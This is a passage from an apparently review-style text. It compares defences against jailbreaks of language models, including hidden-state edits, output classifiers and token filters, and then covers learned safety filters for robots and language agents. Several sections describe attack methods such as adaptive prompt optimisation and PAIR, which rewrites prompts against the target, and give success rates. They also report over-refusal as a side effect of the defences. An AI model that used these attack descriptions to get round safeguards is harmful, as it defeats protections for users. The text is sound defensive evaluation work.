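Language models are easier to test than robots. A researcher can send a model hundreds of hostile prompts and use a second model, the judge, to label which answers are harmful. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request or surround it with other text to get a safety-trained model to answer it.

### BarrierSteer against known attacks

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They took 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks. They trained the barriers on 320 of them and kept the other 80 for testing. Nine attack methods turned each behaviour into hostile prompts. Some methods search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and others use jailbreaks that people wrote.

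The researchers compared BarrierSteer with six other defences. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Circuit Breaker retrains part of the model so that harmful requests produce different hidden states. Activation Addition and Directional Ablation are older edits that add or remove one fixed direction, and ReFT-r1 learns its direction from examples. SaP, the closest to BarrierSteer, also learns boundaries around the safe hidden states, but its boundaries are flat, and it searches for each edit by gradient descent.

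The table gives the average success rate of the nine attacks, followed by the success rate of a tenth attack that adapts to the defence.

| Model | Nine attacks: unmodified | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: unmodified | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
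| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

Against the nine attacks, BarrierSteer had the lowest average of any defence on all four models. Activation Addition, a 2023 method, changed the average by less than one percentage point on three of the models.

BarrierSteer detects unsafe states and computes a correction for each one. To test which part mattered, the researchers used the learned barriers only as a detector on Gemma-2-9B and applied a fixed edit whenever the detector fired. Attack success fell from 19.5% to 18.2% with Activation Addition as the fixed edit and to 12.5% with Directional Ablation, compared with zero for the full method. Most of the full method's reduction in attack success therefore depends on the computed correction.

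The barriers were tested on 80 behaviours that were not used in training, but the test prompts came from the same nine attack methods as the training prompts. The HarmBench classifier that scored the test answers had also labelled the training answers safe or unsafe, so a low score partly means that the edit has learned to satisfy that classifier. An output filter that ran the same classifier and blocked everything it flagged would score 0%. It would also need a lot of compute, since the classifier has 13 billion parameters, more than any of the four models whose outputs it would check.

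A score of 0% also covers only the answers that the models gave. Tran and colleagues always had the model pick its most likely next token, which produces one answer per prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that such a refusal shows only that this one answer is safe. The paper proposes measuring harmful reachability, the probability that an answer sampled at random from the model is harmful, and estimates it by exploring a limited tree of likely continuations. For example, if 1% of a model's sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, its most likely answer may still be a refusal, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

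### An attack that adapts to the defence

The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the model with the edit switched on. Tran and colleagues used it only for testing. BarrierSteer almost stopped it on Llama2-7B, but on Gemma-2-9B the attack still succeeded 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs.

Some of the simpler defences did as well or better here, but they made the models worse in other ways. Directional Ablation cut the attack's success rate to 32% on Gemma-2-9B, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74% to 50%. On Llama2-7B, Self-Reminder cut the success rate to 2%, about the same as BarrierSteer, but raised over-refusal from 42% to 68%.

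BarrierSteer's results depend heavily on its strength, the gain α in the barrier condition. Tran and colleagues write that they used a strength of 0.01 for their main results, but those results match their full tables at 0.01 only for Qwen2-1.5B, and at 0.1 for the other three models. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 19% of the time on Llama2-7B, 61% on Ministral-8B and 73% on Gemma-2-9B, which is slightly more often than with no defence. Gemma-2-9B got little protection at any of the seven strengths they tried, with success rates between 53% and 73%.

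### What a stronger edit costs

A developer could respond by increasing the strength. The table shows the effect on Qwen2-1.5B. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Strength | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62% | 28% | 56% | 24.9% |
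| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 77% | 38% | 7.3% |

At full strength, the edit nearly defeats the attack, but the model also refuses three out of four harmless prompts and loses more than half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU.

BarrierSteer's GSM8K score on this model is oddly insensitive to the editing strength. It halves at the default strength, barely changes at ten times that strength, and is also 13.0% at a tenth of it. SaP, Activation Addition and Directional Ablation all scored between 12% and 13% on this model too. Four different edits are unlikely to do the same damage by chance, so the cause may lie in how the researchers ran the test with editing switched on. ReFT-r1 also edits hidden states but scored 22.9%, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop. The paper's claim that BarrierSteer maintains GSM8K performance holds for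 the other three models but not for this one.

Side effects can also increase suddenly. On Ministral-8B, doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 raised over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cut the GSM8K score from 63% to 10%. Gemma-2-9B was affected much less: even at a strength of 1.0, its over-refusal was 34%, compared with 28% for the unmodified model, and its GSM8K score was 67%. A developer would have to measure this trade-off for each model.

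BarrierSteer's edit takes little computing time. On one H200 graphics processor, it added 2.4 milliseconds to each token that needed correcting. Solving its quadratic program directly, without merging the barriers first, added 34 milliseconds, and SaP added 191 milliseconds with its usual 100 search steps. For one complete set of test answers, Qwen2-1.5B took 35.3 seconds without BarrierSteer, 39.4 seconds with it (about 12% longer), and 102 seconds with SaP.

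### Combining barriers for different harms

Tran and colleagues also tested whether developers can train barriers separately and then combine them. They used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful prompts in 14 categories such as copyright, fraud and violence, and trained one barrier per category for Qwen2-1.5B. The unmodified model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of 1,120 new prompts covering all the categories. The rate averaged 4.7% with a single barrier and fell to 0.86% with all 14 merged.

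The settings make it hard to tell whether this is strong evidence for modular safety rules. The researchers ran this test at a strength of 1.0, and at that strength the same model with its HarmBench barriers refused 77% of harmless prompts. For the merged barriers, they report only the rate of harmful responses, so a model that had stopped giving useful answers to anything would have scored just as well.

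The merging formula may also have made the push stronger. Its smoothing setting κ was 100 in the main tests, which keeps the merged barrier B very close to the smallest individual barrier. For the 14 categories, the researchers used κ = 0.01. With 14 barriers, B can then be as much as ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below the smallest one. If all 14 barriers are zero, the edge of the safe set, B is −264, and the formula requires a correspondingly large correction.

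Tran and colleagues instead say that a small κ worked best because it takes more of the categories into account. But at κ = 50, where B follows the smallest barrier closely, the merged version produced harmful answers 7.6% of the time, worse than the average single barrier. That is surprising if the benefit comes from covering more kinds of harm. A low κ may also make the model less capable. On Gemma-2-9B, with HarmBench barriers and a strength of 0.2, reducing κ from 100 to 1 lowered the MMLU score from 71% to 44%.

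### Forecasting an unsafe answer

BarrierSteer checks the hidden state that the model has just computed. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) instead uses reachability analysis, which engineers apply to cars and aircraft, to predict where the hidden state is heading.

The method starts with a classifier, trained on safety datasets, that gives each hidden state z a score ℓ(z). A low score means failure, that is, a harmful response. The cost of a whole answer is the lowest score it reaches from the present token t to the end of the horizon T:

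J(z_t) = the minimum of ℓ(z_τ) for τ from t to T

Suppose failure means a score below zero, and the next four states would score 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. The present state looks safe, but J, the lowest of these scores, is −0.2, so the system can detect two tokens in advance that the answer will turn harmful. A barrier that checked only the current state would not act until the third token.

The paper also defines the set of prompts that lead to failure no matter which permitted edits the controller makes. These prompts are like the car two feet from the wall. The set is larger if the permitted edits are small. A developer would need to handle the prompts in it another way, such as by blocking the answer.

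Forecasting addresses the complaint that safety mechanisms act too late, but it requires learning to predict which states the model will pass through, in addition to training a classifier to detect harm. Einbinder and colleagues' value filter for tokens relies on a similar forecast.

### Checking every candidate token

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the barrier condition to the output instead. A function h scores the text so far, positive if it is desirable and negative if it is not. As in Ravula and Ramesh's motion planner, each step may lower the score by at most a fraction α of its current value, and the filter blocks any token that would lower it further. If the text currently scores 0.5, a strict setting of α = 0.3 requires a new score of at least 0.35, and a looser setting of 0.8 requires at least 0.1. With α = 1, the new score only has to be zero or more, which makes the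 filter a simple blacklist.

Their experiment used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They defined h as a small sentiment classifier's positive score minus the larger of its negative and neutral scores, so the filter steered the model towards cheerful text. They compared the two barrier settings with the blacklist and with no filter, and report that the barrier condition completed the task with fewer interventions. This suggests that correcting the text early can reduce the number of corrections needed later, as it does for a cart approaching a wall. The experiment included no hostile prompts, so it provides no evidence about them.

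A filter of this kind takes a lot of computation. At each step the program goes through the candidates from the most likely down and runs the classifier on each one until K have passed. With K = 20, a 100-token answer needs at least 2,000 runs of the classifier. BarrierSteer evaluates its barriers once per token, and a classifier that reads only finished text runs once per answer.

Scoring unfinished text also causes errors. Miyaoka and Inoue note in a later version of the work that the sentiment classifier was trained on whole texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". An answer can look undesirable at first but turn out well, so they add a version of the filter that looks several steps ahead.

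A filter can also handle late detection by removing text the model has already generated. *RBCBF* describes a filter that treats a harmful answer as the result of risk building up over many tokens. It chooses where to intervene, rolls the text back to that point, and changes the token probabilities from there. This works only if the user hasn't yet seen the removed text.

### An edit and an output classifier on the same prompts

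Tran and colleagues did not test any output filter. An appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares a hidden-state edit with a commercial text classifier on the same prompts.

CC-Delta edits hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers gave each model a harmful request on its own, then the same request inside a jailbreak, and compared the features on the words the two prompts shared. They used a statistical test to find the features that the jailbreak consistently changed, and ranked them. When the model is in use, CC-Delta pushes the highest-ranked features back towards the values they have without the jailbreak.

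On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks reduced the activity of all top 25 features, and 19 were never active in a jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak often works by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. They found it hard to say what the features represent. The top one responds to text about freedom of speech, and another to text about musicians.

Running the autoencoder at every token would take 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds. But the autoencoder adds up the features to turn them back into a hidden state, so for any chosen settings the whole edit reduces to adding one fixed vector, which takes less than 0.08 milliseconds. In use, CC-Delta is therefore a fixed steering vector like those from before 2025, but with a better direction chosen using the autoencoder.

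The researchers tested CC-Delta on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 fixed jailbreaks and an adaptive attack called PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt up to 20 times in response to the target model's answers. They trained CC-Delta on only five of the fixed jailbreaks. Two judges rated how harmful each answer was, and the safety score is 100 minus their average harm rating on a scale of 0 to 100.

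They also limited how much each edit could reduce the model's usefulness, measured by MMLU, instruction following and fluency. They chose the safest setting at which none of the three fell by more than a given number of points. For the output classifier, they used OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service that flags harmful text. The table gives safety scores, with CC-Delta limited to a loss of 10 points.

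| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: no defence | CC-Delta | Output classifier | PAIR: no defence | CC-Delta | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 77.3 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 19.4 | 25.2 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 41.3 |

The output classifier scored higher than CC-Delta in all eight comparisons, though only narrowly on Qwen-2.5-7B with the fixed jailbreaks. When the same service classified the prompt instead of the answer, it scored even higher on the fixed jailbreaks, from 79 to 84. A plain safety reminder in the prompt scored 77.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, also higher than CC-Delta, with almost no loss of usefulness.

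Assogba and colleagues instead emphasise that a developer can increase the protection CC-Delta gives, while the classifier has only one level. With a loss of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta scored between 63 and 68 against PAIR on three of the models, well above the classifier, but only 34 on Gemma-2-9B. Most of the loss was in instruction following, with a smaller loss in knowledge.

With no limit on the loss, CC-Delta scored about 99 against the fixed jailbreaks on every model. But the fluency of the models' answers to harmful requests fell to 20% on one model and to 6% or less on the other three, so the models were safe only because they wrote nonsense. BarrierSteer's main tests count only harmful answers, so they would not have distinguished a refusal from gibberish.

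The comparison somewhat favors the classifier over the edit. The researchers assumed that the classifier did not reduce usefulness, because it leaves the model unchanged, so they gave it the undefended model's scores. But wrongly blocking a harmless answer does reduce usefulness, and they did not count these errors. Such errors would probably be rare on multiple-choice questions, but could be more common on harmless prompts that mention weapons or drugs.

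Assogba and colleagues call the two methods complementary, which is plausible because one changes the answer and the other checks it. They did not report a test of the two together.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Two of these research groups tested Gemma-2-9B with no defence. Tran and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 19.5%. Assogba and colleagues found a safety score of 56.2, which means an average harm of 43.8 out of 100. Apart from the model, nearly everything about the two tests differed. The first group counted answers that one classifier judged harmful, while the second averaged graded scores from two other judges. The second group also chose its fixed jailbreaks partly by keeping those that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on one of its models. Comparing BarrierSteer's attack success rate of 0% with CC-Delta's safety score of 70.5 therefore cannot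 show which edit is better.

Edits and filters are also hard to compare because they fail in different ways. Blocking an answer removes the harmful text completely but gives the user nothing, so its main drawback is the loss of harmless answers to false alarms. An edit lets the model keep writing, and the result may be a refusal, a useful alternative, a half-harmful answer or nonsense. Under a single attack success rate, the refusal, the useful alternative and the nonsense all score equally well.

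The models in these experiments are also small and old. All came out in 2023 or 2024, and none had more than 9 billion parameters. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer is not ready for production and that testing it on a leading model would require access to that model's hidden states. Only the developer of a closed model can edit its hidden states, whereas outside researchers can add a text classifier to any model they can prompt.

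Such a developer could fairly easily run a better experiment. It would test an edit, an output classifier and the two together on the same sets of hostile and harmless prompts. A model that wasn't used to train either defence would judge the results, and the researchers would count blocked harmless answers and unreadable ones as failures.

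## Experiments with filters that judge a learned state and replace the action

AEGIS fits an ellipsoid around an obstacle, so it cannot represent sweets spilling from an open bag. Latent safety filters are mixed filters for failures like this, which people can recognise in a camera image but cannot describe with an equation. They learn from recorded images what a failure looks like and what leads to it.

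### Learning the safety value from predicted futures

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) build such a filter from recordings of a robot's camera images and actions, including random movements and failures. They train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder turns each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state.

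The researchers then label the images in which something has already gone wrong and use the labels to train a classifier ℓ(z), which gives positive scores to safe states and negative scores to failures. This classifier replaces the distance to a wall in the safety value function V, and the world model's predictions replace the equations of motion.

Computing V exactly on a grid is not feasible, since z had 544 numbers even in a simple car simulation. The researchers instead train a neural network to approximate V by trial and error, using futures that the world model predicts, so this training requires no more real spills. It also produces a fallback policy meant to pick the action with the highest value.

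While the robot runs, the program predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over. The threshold should be zero in theory, but the researchers used 0.3 or 0.4 in their experiments with robot arms to allow for errors.

In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while ℓ was negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

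The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, because a grid can give the exact answer for such a simple system. Their filter received only an image and the car's heading. Its F1 score was 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers or false alarms. A similar filter given the car's true position scored 0.987. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, the image-based fallback kept the car safe in 240 and the position-based fallback in 246.

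In the block task, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%, and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Each result comes from only 50 runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance. A rival filter that estimated the risk of a violation was harder to tune. At its stricter setting, a block still fell in 22% of runs, and the robot left the task unfinished in another 70%.

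For the test on a real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted a bag of Skittles by the closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs (73%). With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

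The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training images. It failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Later work applies latent filters to robots other than arms. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses one on a Unitree G1 robot that has to avoid obstacles while walking, and tests a camera-only version before and after fine-tuning.

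### Correcting an action without stopping the task

The fallback policy gets no reward for lifting the bag, so leaving it on the table scores as well as any other safe action. When the main policy regains control, it may propose the same dangerous lift again. If it does, the filter switches back to the fallback, and the robot makes no progress.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* measured this problem with a policy that only sometimes grasped the bag safely. The researchers ran each filter 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions. Their own method, LatentCBF, replaces the switch with a smaller correction.

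| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without smoother scores | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot completed no more lifts than it did without a filter. LatentCBF roughly doubled the completion rate. Even with no spills in 60 runs, the true spill rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

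LatentCBF estimates Q(z, a), the safety value that would follow from taking action a in state z. An action passes if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ k × (Q(z, safest action) − ε)

where ε is a small allowance for errors and k is a fraction such as 0.85. Suppose the safest action scores 0.50, the policy's proposed lift scores 0.10, and ε is 0.05. A switching filter with a threshold of 0.05 would let the lift through. LatentCBF requires a score of at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.43, so it looks for the action closest to the lift that scores that much. When the researchers replayed an unsafe diagonal lift on the real arm, the filter removed most of the upward motion and let the robot slide the bag along the table.

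This search needs scores that differ between actions. An ordinary failure classifier gives nearly all safe states the same high score, and the score drops sharply only at the point of failure. V has the same shape, so every action looks equally safe until it is almost too late to prevent failure. The researchers trained the classifier with a penalty that makes its score change gradually between safe and failed examples, without new labels. In a car simulation, the penalty reduced the largest jump in the score between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 on average.

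They also prove that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, the slope of V cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the classifier's slope. A gradual classifier therefore guarantees a gradual V, but the proof does not show that a steep classifier must produce a steep V. The table is better evidence for the change, since the version without the change did no better than switching.

The researchers also took half the training data from the main policy, because training V only on the fallback's actions leaves it unreliable for the actions that a working robot proposes, such as dragging the bag. Without this step, the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials with the replayed lift. However, the filter is now partly fitted to the main policy, so it may need retraining if a developer replaces that policy.

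LatentCBF worked best from the starting position where the policy always grasped the bag dangerously. It succeeded 100% of the time there, compared with 10% for the switching filter. Where the policy's grasp varied, LatentCBF succeeded only 40% of the time, and the switching filter 5%. Some of LatentCBF's corrections moved the robot into situations that were not covered in the policy's training, as AEGIS sometimes did.

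The method is fast enough for a real robot because it scores actions directly. It can compare 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model on each candidate instead took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates and ran out of memory at 50.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

A latent filter can prevent only the failures that its world model can predict. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car and two forbidden regions, one of which was missing from the training recordings. When they simulated a drive into that region with the world model, the car jumped to a safe place. A safety value learned from such predictions would rate the drive as safe.

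Their solution, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar situations as failures. Several small networks each predict the next latent state, and the program measures how much they disagree. It then uses a new score in place of ℓ(z):

min{ ℓ(z), κ × (limit − disagreement) }

Here κ is a positive constant, so the score is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds the limit. Because V is learned from this score, the fallback policy also learns to avoid unfamiliar states before it reaches them.

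Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They used 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

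UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the plain filter but overrode about five times as many steps. A version that measured disagreement without separating unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness had slightly fewer failures, 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

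Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses held-out examples to set the limit on disagreement. This guarantees that the filter will seldom mistake a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. It doesn't limit how often the filter will miss an unfamiliar hazard, because nobody has examples of such hazards to calibrate it with.

Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery zone to a car simulation, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, and the car hit the obstacle.

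At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the prediction error directly by comparing the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. The recent errors determine a radius, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the next predicted state. For example, if V is 0.4 at the predicted state and the threshold is 0.15, the lowest nearby value might be 0.35 while predictions are accurate, so the action passes. After the car starts to slide, the radius grows, the lowest value might fall to 0.05, and the fallback takes over. In the slippery-zone test, the fallback took over early enough to avoid the obstacle.

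The new filter was also tested on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded successes and failures with the new filter and three others. When the robot jerked the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the world model received its images ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

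The new filter was not always the safest. UNISafe had the fewest failures in a simulated task where the arm had to avoid a vase and the researchers deliberately mismatched the world model. But UNISafe also stalled often, and the new filter completed more tasks. Cao and Bansal's method takes 39.6 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others, but this fits within the 67 milliseconds between the robot's commands.

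Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. With their settings for the real arm, the theorem implies that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of the steps plus 17 steps. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 62 steps, which is weak. The theorem also doesn't limit accidents directly, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts to intervene.

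### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A world model can predict its own latent states well and still fail to represent a hazard. Its encoder learns to keep information that helps with prediction, which may not include everything that matters for safety. If a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same latent state, any filter that reads it must make the same decision for both. A filter set to miss very few dangers will then refuse many safe actions.

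Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this problem by grouping recorded moves into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe moves whose cell also contains an unsafe move. If 30 of 100 safe moves share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 to refuse all the unsafe moves. Mootz and colleagues use the same count to prove that any such filter must refuse a share of safe moves at least as large as the overlap. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but it cannot separate identical latent states.

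In the experiment, a planner pushed a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed were available as measurements, but the block appeared only in the camera image. The experiment compared three filters, each with a threshold chosen to accept about 2% of hazardous moves.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe moves refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
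|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A latent state trained for both planning and safety | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut this to 7%. The other two filters cut it further, to 4% and 1%, partly because they stopped the ball so often.

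The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same move safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that read the planner's latent state never distinguished the two scenes in a pair, while the separate encoder's filter made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs. This is a strong argument against building a filter on the policy's own hidden state, since the filter will miss whatever the policy misses.

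All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the conformal method is meant to ensure, but the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. This weakness doesn't show in the overall rate because most hazards involved the walls, and a filter needs only the ball's position to avoid those.

The 2% limit applies to moves like the random ones in the calibration data, but a planner chooses its moves differently. The researchers also tested only one maze and one world model, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other robots.

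### Finding the target in a policy's attention

Reading the policy's hidden state can still be useful for identifying the policy's goal. AEGIS identifies an obstacle once, at the start of a task, because its vision-language model is too slow to run continuously. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* instead tracks every movable object, so it has to identify which one the robot is supposed to touch. It reads this from π0.5's hidden state.

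Each layer of π0.5 has several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers scored every head over four simulated runs and found one, in layer 12, that gave high weight to the parts of the image showing the object the robot was about to reach. At each step, their program adds up this weight for each object over recent images and divides it by the object's size in the image. The program takes the object with the highest result as the target, and a CBF filter treats the others as obstacles. If no object clearly leads, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

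The filter was tested on SafeLIBERO, the benchmark from the AEGIS experiments, with added obstacles that move for a second and a half. The main comparison was with a filter that received the obstacle's true position from the simulator, but only at the start. The table shows results averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Test | No filter | Obstacle located once | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
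| Still obstacles: runs with a collision | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Still obstacles: tasks completed without one | 16% | 59% | 57% |
| Moving obstacles: runs with a collision | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Moving obstacles: tasks completed without one | 21% | 26% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, the new filter's collision rate was about 44 percentage points lower than that of the filter that located the obstacle only once. Much of this improvement must come from tracking, since the other filter was avoiding a place the obstacle had left. The researchers did not test a tracking filter that was told the true target, so the experiment does not show how much the attention head contributed. With still obstacles, the new filter had a higher collision rate in seven of the eight comparisons. In the worst case, its rate was 39.5%, compared with 14% for the other filter.

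The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds to run, just under the 50 milliseconds between commands. Most of that time is spent finding and tracking objects, and reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds.

The filter relies on the policy to choose the right object, because it stops protecting whatever object the policy is aiming for. If π0.5 reaches for the wrong object, the filter allows the contact. The filter also protects only the gripper, and the researchers describe its safety margin as practical rather than a formal certificate.

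### Helping a language-model agent recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the safety value function to language-model agents, which observe the world through text. Their filter, ReGuard, is a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They trained it by trial and error in simulators, scoring each step by its outcome, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. ReGuard estimates how close the agent will come to failure after a proposed action. If it predicts a failure, it replaces the action with one of its own.

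In the main test, a car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. The model received a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers first let each model drive the car by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| Controller with full access to the car's state | 85.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% |
| Short-sighted model, trained on the full-access controller's choices | 81.9% |
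| Short-sighted model, trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% |

The short-sighted models learned from a judgment of each action rather than from what happened later. This worked well when the judge was a controller that could already avoid crashes, but badly when it was a language model. The language model is the more realistic case, because a developer who had the perfect controller wouldn't need to train another.

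ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It correctly passed 99% of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but it flagged only 56% (its true negative rate) of the actions that led to a failure despite the fallback. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates its fallback's ability.

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove. For comparison, they trained a classifier in the style of Llama Guard, a widely used text filter, to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. The classifier stopped the agent when it predicted one. This gave the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before the crash. But the success rate was no higher than with no guardrail, since a stopped run never reaches the goal. In a real car moving at speed, stopping the controller would not by itself prevent a crash.

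Adding a recovery policy to the classifier hardly raised the success rate, even with the short-sighted policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time alone. The classifier gave a warning only when the next action would cause a failure, and by then it was often too late to avoid it. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models because its monitor predicts further ahead, which gives its fallback time to act.

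The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is too small to support a conclusion.

In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by a language model. The driver's success rate rose from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% if the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent. However, the researchers put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so these figures mainly measure how well it persuaded the driver. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator with realistic outcomes, which many tasks for language-model agents do not have.

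### How much of the guarantee remains

Mixed filters keep some of the practical advantages of overrides. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter with a human operator and two different policies, and Pandya and colleagues protected three language models without access to their weights. In both studies, the filter could replace any action, regardless of how it was chosen.

The mathematical guarantee is much harder to keep when a filter judges a learned state. According to Mootz and colleagues, Lutkus and colleagues proved that a barrier function on a latent state can keep the real system safe if it leaves a large enough margin for errors in the world model. Earlier work by Mootz and colleagues adds another margin for real states that differ in safety but share a latent state. These margins work like the one for the cart's faulty distance sensor, but calculating them requires the system's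 true state, which is usually unavailable when a robot needs a learned one.

A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain but weaker. Suppose a filter accepts 2% of hazardous actions, and a policy proposes 50 such actions in a week. If the filter's errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, whereas a CBF filter whose assumptions hold would accept none.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, calls latent filters "indispensable empirical safeguards" that lack strict guarantees. Relying on them seems right for spills and toppling blocks, where engineers had no proof of safety to give up. But they are a poor choice for avoiding a wall whose distance the robot can measure, so a robot that faces both kinds of hazard also needs a conventional filter.

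## Tests under changed conditions and attack

Most experiments so far tested a mechanism in situations much like those its developers had prepared for. Once a system is in use, people make new kinds of requests, developers replace the policy, someone adds a rule, and attackers look for weaknesses. Researchers have rarely tested edits and overrides under the same change, so the evidence for each usually comes from separate experiments.

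### New inputs

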